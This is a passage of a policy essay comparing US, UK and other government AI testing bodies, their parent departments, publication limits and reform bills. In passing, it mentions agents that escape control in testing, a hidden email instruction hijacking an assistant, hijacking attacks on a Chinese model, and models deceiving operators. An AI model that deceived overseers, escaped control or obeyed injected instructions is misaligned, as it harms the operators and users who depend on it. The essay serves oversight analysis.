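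The centre's tasks hardly changed. The current mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, uses "SI" instead of "AI" almost throughout. The only other substantive change is that, in two places, the centre now works with "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Someone who read only the mandate would conclude that little had happened to the centre between June 2025 and the end of 2026.

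### Directors, and an order to stop publishing

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and lasted four days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The article argues for a stronger CAISI, but nobody seems to dispute that he was dismissed. The motive is less certain. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, wrote only that "many believe" this explanation (Khanna, 2026).

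Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Khanna calls this a resignation but also asks Lutnick about press reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting head, and still held both jobs in November. The NIST director can overrule the centre's head, so with Raman in both jobs, there is nobody whose only job is to argue for the centre.

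In May the Commerce Department took down part of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. According to Transformer, the department gave no explanation. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

The June order followed an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the executive order assigned a new, classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Commerce Department, which already had an AI testing centre, was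 not among the three.

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its account. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who ordered it. Some in the administration thought the executive order gave a new group work the centre already did. The centre would keep testing models for the government but might not be able to tell the public what it found.

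Much of the evidence for the halt may go back to one newspaper's unnamed sources. Budd, a Republican, and Khanna, a Democrat, both mention the halt in letters, but Budd writes only of "reports" and Khanna cites the Journal and Transformer. The account could still be correct, and the officials who received the letters had an easy opportunity to deny it.

There is also a reasonable case for secrecy, because a report that explains exactly how a model breaks into a network could help somebody repeat the attack. Budd accepted this and asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible". His main argument for publishing was that companies and researchers use the centre's findings to avoid unsafe Chinese models and to build better tests.

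### What the centre published after June

The centre did not stop publishing for long. NIST lists five announcements between the reported order and the end of November:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| **July 17** | Assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 |
| **July 23** | Joint assessment, with Britain's AISI, of the Chinese model Kimi K3 |
| **September 17** | Assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 |
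| **October 16** | Voluntary guidance on AI agents that escape control in training or testing |
| **November 24** | Draft guidance on measuring how far AI helps people carry out harmful tasks |

The Associated Press nevertheless reported on November 8, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That claim is too broad, and the story later refers more narrowly to reports on "certain AI systems".

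The administration may have dropped the ban after Budd's letter, which he released seventeen days before the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared. The ban may never have covered Chinese models, or officials may now decide case by case, which would amount to clearance. Nobody in the government has publicly said which explanation is correct.

The centre completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, according to the summary page, CAISI (2026). The full assessment is dated July 8 but gives the developer's market value "as of July 17, 2026", so somebody edited the document after its official date. An official outside the centre could have been reviewing it during those nine days, or an author could have updated a number on the morning of release. There is no sign that anyone changed a test result.

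The choice of models is more informative. All three assessments cover Chinese models, and NIST lists no full evaluation devoted to an American model since the joint test of o1 in December 2024. The reported order came eighteen months after that test, so it can't have started the pattern. Two of the four DeepSeek and Kimi assessments on NIST's site also date from 2025, including CAISI's November assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking.

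The evidence fits two explanations equally well. One is that a business department publishes the flaws of foreign products and keeps quiet about American ones. The other is that the centre can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, while a company that shares a closed American model may do so on condition that the results stay private.

American models still appear in the reports for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives their names and scores, which show that Mythos Preview did much better on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5. The Kimi K3 assessment, released six days later, compares Kimi with an unnamed group of the "most cyber-capable" American models, so a bank couldn't use it to tell which American model posed the greatest threat. On average, the models in this group built an attack that could take control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

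The centre has also dropped a subject, Chinese propaganda. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025, it was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Khanna complained in August that it had stopped publishing on this. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, cyberattacks, hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on propaganda. This omission fits poorly with the theory that officials want the centre to publish whatever makes American products look good, because a finding of Chinese propaganda would have done that. A shortage of staff, or a dispute with a security agency over who should cover the subject, would better explain it.

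The published results don't look slanted either. The centre found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models, but also that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. Someone trying to discredit the model would have left out the second finding. Readers can also check some of the numbers against each other. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the first July report and 24% in the second. Different test settings may well explain the gap, but outsiders can ask about it only because both figures are public.

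### The case for moving closer to the White House

According to the Associated Press, officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office in the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the conversations and spoke on condition of anonymity. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim is plausible, given who dismissed Burns, but anonymous accounts are weaker evidence than a published order would be.

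Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might mute or alter findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped the government could put nonpartisan experts in charge. The critics' concern has some basis. In September Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and a damaging report from his administration's testers would suggest that they were not doing so.

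Others argue that the centre would gain prominence and perhaps money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, even though most of the leading companies are in the United States. A report that goes directly to the president's staff is more likely to affect a decision than one that has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department first. The centre also has a rival in the NSA. If it has no supporters in the White House, the classified process could take over its work and the public would get nothing.

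This second argument is better than it first appears, because the centre's place in Commerce has not protected it. Even though the centre was formally two layers away, the White House was able to remove its director within days and, if the Journal is right, stop its reports. With an official reporting line, outsiders would at least know whom to blame. The informal one seems to give the White House influence over the centre without bringing the centre White House money, since its allocation was still $10 million in November.

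The centre appears to have kept a place beside the security agencies. The October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), carries the names of NIST, NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, including notifying the government and informing the public. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the centre's next draft by February 22, 2027. The centre can evidently still publish guidance on methods, which names no company and is much less likely to annoy one.

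The Associated Press reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so AI companies do not necessarily want it kept quiet. A company may prefer one competent government tester to several competing ones, or to a regulator. OpenAI's support could protect the centre as farmers once protected the Weather Bureau, but readers might then wonder how freely the centre would criticise the company.

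### Britain's institute moves next to the prime minister

Britain's AI Security Institute has been close to the prime minister from the start. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it originated in a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government set up a taskforce that year with £100 million and an outside chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, then called the AI Safety Institute.

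The UK's AI Safety Institute belonged to DSIT, the science and technology department. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States also narrowed its institute's list of risks when it renamed it a few months later. But the British institute's purpose was still to inform the state, and the government didn't ask it to speak for industry.

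Ministers have been careful to describe it as a source of evidence, not a regulator. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said its role is to build an evidence base on AI risks, including the risk that people lose control of advanced systems.

The AI Security Institute publishes widely. In December 2025, after two years of testing models, it released its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the spring of 2026 it published work on subjects including whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and how fast their cyber abilities are growing. It also announced a partnership with its Australian counterpart. In July it published its own results for two named Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

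The institute has a budget of about $80 million a year, roughly eight times the American centre's, and calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. It would be expected to publish more than the centre, so the difference in output is poor evidence that DSIT was a better parent than Commerce.

On July 22, 2026, Andy Burnham's new government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work. Responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector use of AI moved with it. The Cabinet Office also announced an AI Taskforce, with an adviser to the prime minister, to drive overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth.

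Putting the testers beside the people who promote AI creates a conflict of interest. Suppose the civil service is about to give an AI assistant to 100,000 officials, and the institute finds that a hidden instruction in an email can take it over. The officials in charge of adoption would want to know before signing the contract, but if they had already signed it, they would have a reason to keep the finding out of the newspapers. The United States has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before federal offices buy it.

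The conflict isn't new, however. DSIT had also been responsible for both the institute and AI in the public sector, and the two moved together in July. The move mainly brought them closer to the prime minister, and the institute had already been close. Under the previous government, Jade Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer at the same time. When the trends report came out, a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, quoted her in both roles praising it.

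Since the move, ministers and the institute have made joint public statements more often than a statistician would be comfortable with. On October 12, the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a joint press release with the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department. It promised that new measures would leave Britain better protected. If those measures fail, the institute may have to report that a policy it helped to announce didn't work.

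### The letter of November 29

The institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham on November 29. The prime minister's office published it the next day, and the institute posted it on its website as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors warned that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it, according to BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack*, a short summary of a BBC story.

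Few evaluators can warn the head of government and publish the warning within a day. The institute's ability to do so is the best evidence so far that closeness to the prime minister has helped its mission. Equivalent officials in the United States were reportedly having trouble publishing at all.

The letter is much weaker evidence of independence. On the day it came out, Burnham told Parliament that attackers had probably used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and he wanted other governments to agree on global rules at a summit in Manchester in 2027. A warning from his own experts supported that campaign. A better test would be a letter the prime minister did not want, such as a warning that a model his government had bought was unsafe or that his rules would not work. The institute's directors may be willing to write one, but nobody outside can know that yet.

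The transfer is also too recent to judge. On the day the letter appeared, four months after the move, the footer of the institute's website still placed it in DSIT. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out one day after the move, so the institute did its work on it while still in DSIT. Taylor (2026), in an October magazine article, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, was already asking whether the institute was fit for its purpose as calls for regulation grew. But critics' main concern, that the institute has no power over companies, would have applied in DSIT too.

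### Testing by permission

Neither the British institute nor the American centre can make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about this in Parliament. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help reduce them. He also pointed out that he had given Narayan, the minister for AI safety, a seat at the Cabinet table, though this would not give the institute access to the model.

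Statistical offices have a related problem. Britain's labour force survey broke down when too few households agreed to answer. But losing one household hardly affects a survey. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so a single refusal can leave an evaluator knowing nothing about the model that matters most.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to share a model with the institute. It values what it would learn from the tests at 2 units, and the harm from publication of a serious flaw at 10. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the tests will find such a flaw, the expected harm is 3, which is more than the benefit, so it withholds the model. If the institute promises time to repair any flaw before it publishes, and this reduces the harm to 4, the expected harm falls to 1.2 and the company shares the model.

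An evaluator without legal powers therefore has a reason to be discreet, whichever department it belongs to. Its discretion can still serve the public, who are safer when flaws are fixed even if they never hear about them. In the press release on the trends report, Narayan stressed that the institute works with developers to find weaknesses and fix them before many people use a system. But an institute that always reported privately would have no public record, and outsiders would have to take its competence on trust.

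The parent department can give a company more reason to cooperate. A company might share a model with the Cabinet Office because it wants government contracts or access to the prime minister. It might share one with the American centre because the Commerce Department can help it abroad. In both cases, the benefits that encourage the company to cooperate also make outsiders suspicious.

### Other governments' choices

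The European Union is the main exception to voluntary access. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand information about general-purpose AI models, test them itself and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could only begin using these powers in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of their use. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and might hesitate to fine a large American company during a tariff dispute.

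Japan, South Korea and Canada all launched institutes in 2024. Korea's is part of a public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, so its yearly budget is even smaller than the American centre's.

| | Where it sits | Can it compel access? | What else its home does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States (CAISSI)** | NIST, in the Commerce Department | No | Promotes American business |
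| **Britain (AISI)** | Cabinet Office | No | Leads AI strategy and the use of AI in government |
| **European Union (AI Office)** | European Commission | Yes, for general-purpose models | Promotes European AI |
| **Japan** | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | No | Promotes IT skills and cybersecurity |
| **South Korea** | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No | Develops new technology, including AI |
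| **Canada** | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | No | Supports industry and research |

Every one of these parent bodies also promotes technology in some way. None works for a legislature, as the Congressional Budget Office does, or has its own board under its own law, as the UK Statistics Authority does. The comparison can't show what an evaluator would gain from a parent with no stake in the industry, because no evaluator here has had one.

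We also can't isolate the effect of a parent department from the history of any single body. The oldest are three years old, whereas the US weather service spent about half a century in the Department of Agriculture. Britain's institute got a new department, a new prime minister and a minister in Cabinet at nearly the same time, while public alarm about AI was rising. In the United States, the centre's difficulties coincided with a new classified testing process and with a dispute between the administration and Anthropic, and Burns might have kept his job in the same department if he had previously worked for Google.

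The evaluators have one advantage over most forecasters because several of them can test the same open-weight model. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026. In September the American centre called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, also found it strong at building attacks. On October 30 Japan's institute published its own tests. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

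These testers have different parent organisations and different motives, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that none of them invented the result. If the Commerce Department had pressed its centre to exaggerate the danger of a Chinese model, the Japanese tests would probably have exposed the exaggeration. An outside laboratory could check results for a closed American model in the same way only if the company let it.

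## Proposals for placing AI evaluators, tested against the record

Most American proposals would leave AI testing in the Commerce Department and give the testers more money, legal powers or both. Others would put it in the Energy Department, in a contractor-run laboratory, or with private auditors assigned by a public body. In Britain, a committee of MPs has listed powers that the AI Security Institute lacks. None of these proposals is law, and any American bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

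### A stronger centre in Commerce

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), one of the mildest bills, would write the Commerce centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double what Congress allowed the centre in 2026. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached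 the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The bill's stated purpose is continued American leadership in developing AI as well as evaluating it, so the centre would still have a promoter's job alongside a tester's. Other proposals would give the government power over the release of models:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test | Power over release | Status in early December 2026 |
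|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, revised** | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Commerce regulator can block dangerous models | No Republican sponsor |
| **MONITOR Act** | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Companies need approval before release | Introduced on December 3 |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
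| **Cantwell framework** | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Government and outside experts | No release before an independent audit | Principles without bill text |
| **AI Risk Evaluation Act** | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Energy Department | No release unless the company takes part in testing | Introduced in September 2025 |

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for the most capable models, as Policy Gradients explains. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

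Under an earlier draft of the bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director, according to a guide from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The battery-additive affair of 1953, in the same department, shows the risk of this arrangement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI and describes powers to test and block models, but no right for the testers to publish without clearance. The law that protects the Energy Information Administration (EIA) already contains a sentence Congress could use to grant that right.

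The same draft did include one useful protection. State attorneys general could have enforced the rules and received companies' confidential filings, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure." A Commerce Secretary would have trouble suppressing evidence that several states also held. In return, the draft would have overridden many of the states' own AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

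If a test result can block a model, people also have more reason to change it. The EU's 3% deficit limit seems to have distorted governments' budget forecasts. A score that decides whether a company can sell its model would attract similar pressure from the company and from any official who wants the model released. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary would oversee the testers and decide what to do about their findings. The Dutch divide the equivalent budget jobs between the CPB and the Council of State. Congress could get some of the same benefit by requiring the centre to record its result before the Secretary decides.

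There is still a good case for Commerce. NIST has more than a century of experience in measurement, and the centre already has staff, test equipment and agreements with companies. Companies may be more willing to show a model to a department that helps them sell abroad. The Weather Bureau gained from similar ties when it moved to Agriculture, which brought new money and products that farmers wanted. But the argument about cooperation would be much weaker if a law compelled access, because companies would have to deal with whichever department did the testing.

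Funding may matter more than the choice of department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement constrains companies only as far as the testing centre has the capacity to enforce it. If companies release models faster than the centre can assess them, officials will have to delay releases or allow some without a full assessment, and the companies will lobby against delays. An underfunded tester with strong legal powers could end up like the National Center for Education Statistics, which lost most of its staff but kept its right to publish.

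### Testing in the Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would give government testers much stronger powers. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to hand over code, training data and model weights when the Energy Secretary asked. A company that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

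The bill would put the Energy Secretary in charge of the programme. It would give the programme no separate head or budget and set no rule on who clears its reports. This is odd, because the EIA, in the same department, can publish without anyone's approval. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would give the testers a reason to stay on good terms with Congress.

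The case for placing AI evaluators in the Department of Energy is that it has relevant expertise and can handle secrets. The department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, so it already has people with security clearances and places where they can discuss dangerous results. It has 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 staff, according to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Senate aide says that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon may need national security expertise, but that outside testers might know more about whether an AI agent deceives its operators or escapes from a test. Putting all AI testing in one place may therefore be the wrong aim.

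The Department of Energy has an interest in AI, since the 2024 bill was meant to promote the use of AI in the department's work. But the department would mostly be a user, and users have reason to want to find flaws. General Borum is an encouraging precedent, since he relied on forecasts and had aircraft at risk from storms at Tinker Air Force Base.

The record after Tinker is less encouraging, because military bases received tornado warnings that the public did not. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme would test models in secret and report to the company concerned. Congress would get a detailed plan for regulation within 360 days, with yearly updates. Classified results can protect people only if somebody has the job of turning them into warnings, and the bill makes no provision for telling hospitals or banks that a model has become good at breaking into networks like theirs.

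### A contractor's laboratory, or assigned auditors

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a way round federal pay rules. The Commerce Department would fund a research centre and choose an outside organisation to manage it, much as NASA funds the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology runs it. The managing organisation would presumably hire the director. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much. A laboratory outside the civil service could pay more and offer researchers the freedom to publish.

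Staff with other good job options are also harder to pressure. The Bureau of Standards' missile engineers helped save their director's job in 1953 because they could easily have left. A government tester who could easily get a job at an AI company has similar leverage, though one who hopes for that job may test the company's model less strictly.

The sponsoring department would still control the contract and the money. Experts cited in the proposal think a good sponsor decides what a laboratory studies and lets the laboratory decide how, but sponsors have not always done this. The Energy Department increased its oversight of such laboratories after complaints about how it managed them, and people then complained of micromanagement. The new laboratory would also support export promotion and trade negotiations, so it would have the same conflict as the Commerce centre. One possible remedy is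 to give it several government customers, as the Met Office has, so that it does not depend on a single one for its funding.

A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a full-sized version to an existing software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year. The government would need to find the money and choose a manager, and recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

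The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed keeping most testing private but stopping companies from choosing their own testers. Its policy memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, describes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Fees from companies that opt in would help pay for the system. The clearinghouse, which remains a proposal, would oversee the auditors without testing models itself or promoting the industry.

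Evidence for assigning auditors comes from a very different industry. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the people who audited their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors then falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone achieved. A smokestack reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about what an AI model might do. Still, the result is evidence against letting companies pick their auditors, and competition among auditors would not fix that problem by itself. The opt-in fee is the weak part of the plan if companies with something to hide can stay out.

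Garcia and Siegel Singh propose private auditors partly because they expect independent federal agencies to become less independent. They cite recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of an independent commission. If they are right, Congress may not be able to protect the head of an American testing agency from dismissal as British law protects the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). It could instead put the agency within the legislative branch, like the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). That agency could test models and report the results but probably couldn't license them, because the Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give executive powers to an official whom it can remove.

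The Institute for Security and Technology has a simpler objection to a new market of auditors. It argues that because only about five companies make the most advanced models, government testing could be faster and more independent. Losing one of so few potential clients would also hurt an auditor financially.

### Close to the president or prime minister

Of the proposals here, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would give testers the most direct route to people who can act on their warnings. It would make the director of an enlarged centre the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put threat assessments in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the council's deputies.

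Placing an evaluator in central government has worked before. Britain's Central Statistical Office coordinated departments' figures from there for decades. But the pressure on American agencies in 1971, 2019 and 2025 came from the White House. A confidential adviser to the president may also find it hard to contradict the president in public.

Britain already combines AI evaluation with policy advice. In September the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). She can bring test results straight into policy discussions, but outsiders will find it harder to tell the institute's view from the government's.

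The White House has created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). It has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would create a Cabinet-level Department of AI and permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A department whose job was to police AI would have less reason than Commerce to play down a danger, but it might have more reason to exaggerate one, as a civil defence ministry has reason to warn of a flood that probably won't come.

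### A statute for the British institute

On November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. They include the lack of a legal right to examine models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of a power to stop a dangerous system. These gaps concern what the state can do to companies, but none of the ten headings concerns who appoints the institute's head or who clears its reports.

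Parliament could apply the OBR's rules on appointment, dismissal and publication to the institute, and give it a similar right to information held by companies. The institute would still depend on ministers for its funding, as the OBR does.

There is only modest evidence that this would help. Beetsma and colleagues' estimate of how far fiscal councils reduce optimism was too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the Office for National Statistics let the quality of its labour force survey decline despite being independent. A statute wouldn't necessarily raise the public's trust either, since Northern Ireland's statisticians seem to be trusted about as much while working inside a finance ministry. The institute's more important readers are probably companies and foreign governments, which are more likely than the public to notice who can sack its directors.

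Whether the institute should also become a regulator is a harder question. Taylor writes that it is already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Companies now show it their models voluntarily, and they might tell it less if it could fine them. Oil companies filling in EIA forms had a similar reason for caution. Parliament could give the institute the right to examine models and give another body the power to block their release. That body would need to see the results, so companies would still be wary, but the institute would not have to defend regulatory decisions of its own.

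### Harms too rare to score

The case for trusting professional reputation depends on forecasters eventually finding out whether they were right, as weather and budget forecasters do. That case is much weaker for rare AI disasters. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a certain disaster at 1% a year, another puts it at 3%, and thirty years pass without it happening. The chance of such a quiet period is 74% if the first evaluator is right and 40% if the second is, so the record would only mildly favour the first.

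A forecast could be hard to score even if the event did happen. Hawley and Blumenthal want data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which under their bill include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Honest people could disagree about whether such an erosion had already occurred.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If testers find that a model can break into a bank and its developer repairs the safeguards, no attack follows and the warning looks like a false alarm. Finley had a milder version of this problem, since a tornado he had predicted counted against him if nobody saw it. Evaluators can partly solve this by retesting the model after the repair and keeping both results.

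The best available substitute is to score predictions that come due soon. The Federation's national laboratory would develop tests that predict how models perform on real tasks. An evaluator could, for example, give a 70% chance that a freely downloadable model will complete a particular simulated attack by June. Fifty such predictions a year would give outsiders a usable Brier score. SAFE AI, Cantwell's framework and the British committee would all make companies report serious incidents, which would supply real outcomes to compare with the forecasts. The review board proposed in a bipartisan bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*) might also help if it investigated near misses as carefully as disasters.

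A forecaster can be good at predicting next month's test scores and poor at judging whether a model will ever escape human control, so a record on the first can't fully replace a record on the second. With less of a record to judge by, outsiders have to rely more on what they know about an evaluator's motives and protections. The choice of parent department therefore matters more for AI evaluators than for a weather service, whose forecasts anyone can check the next day.

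### Needing the company's permission

AI testers usually need a company's consent to examine an unreleased model, whereas meteorologists need no such consent to measure a storm. A tester that follows a lesson from weather forecasting, to publish freely and serve the public first, can therefore lose its access. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies wrote that voluntary agreements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want mandatory, independent audits.

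In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to share a model, the expected harm exceeded the benefit by 1 unit. A legal penalty of more than 1 unit for refusing would reverse the decision, even if the institute did not promise secrecy. Testers with legal access can therefore publish more.

The penalty has to be large enough to deter developers. Hawley and Blumenthal's minimum fine of $1 million a day would take under 2% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $20 billion a year. Their ban on releasing the model would be a stronger deterrent, but it covers only release outside the company. A developer could keep using a powerful model internally while it argued with the department and paid the fine. SAFE AI is stricter because government evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally.

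Compulsion may also yield less information, because a company acting under orders can limit itself to what the law lists, while one that shares a model willingly may explain where its own staff think the weak points are. Evaluators inside the company would learn more, but they would work every day beside the people whose product they were judging and might hope to join them. Rotating evaluators between companies and paying them well enough to stay in government would help them stay independent.

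### Results that could help an attacker

An unlimited right to publish suits the EIA but would be reckless for an AI evaluator, because the details of an AI model's attacks, unlike most rain forecasts, may be harmful to publish. Secrecy about AI tests also has no obvious end date, unlike Britain's wartime ban on public weather forecasts.

In computer security, researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it before they publish. An AI evaluator could likewise withhold the details of an attack while still reporting how dangerous the model is. An open-ended delay would let a government decide whether those details were ever published, which amounts to clearance. A safer rule would set a maximum delay in advance and require anyone who extends it to publish a reason. The crop reports are a useful model, because the Agriculture Department keeps them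 strictly secret, but only until a publicly known time.

Delay does little good once a company has published a model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy and the company can't fix copies already in use. The British committee asks for stronger safeguards before such releases, which requires testing the models first.

### Models that change within months

The AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models had exceeded that trend (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, models tested a year ago could complete tasks only about a fifth as long as current models can. A budget office can spend weeks on a forecast and leave it unchanged for half a year, but an AI evaluator that did the same would often be describing a model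 that people had stopped using.

Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, models would by then complete tasks about 12 times as long as they can now. The national laboratory would also take about 18 months to open. The existing centres can start testing immediately, an advantage that doesn't depend on their parent departments.

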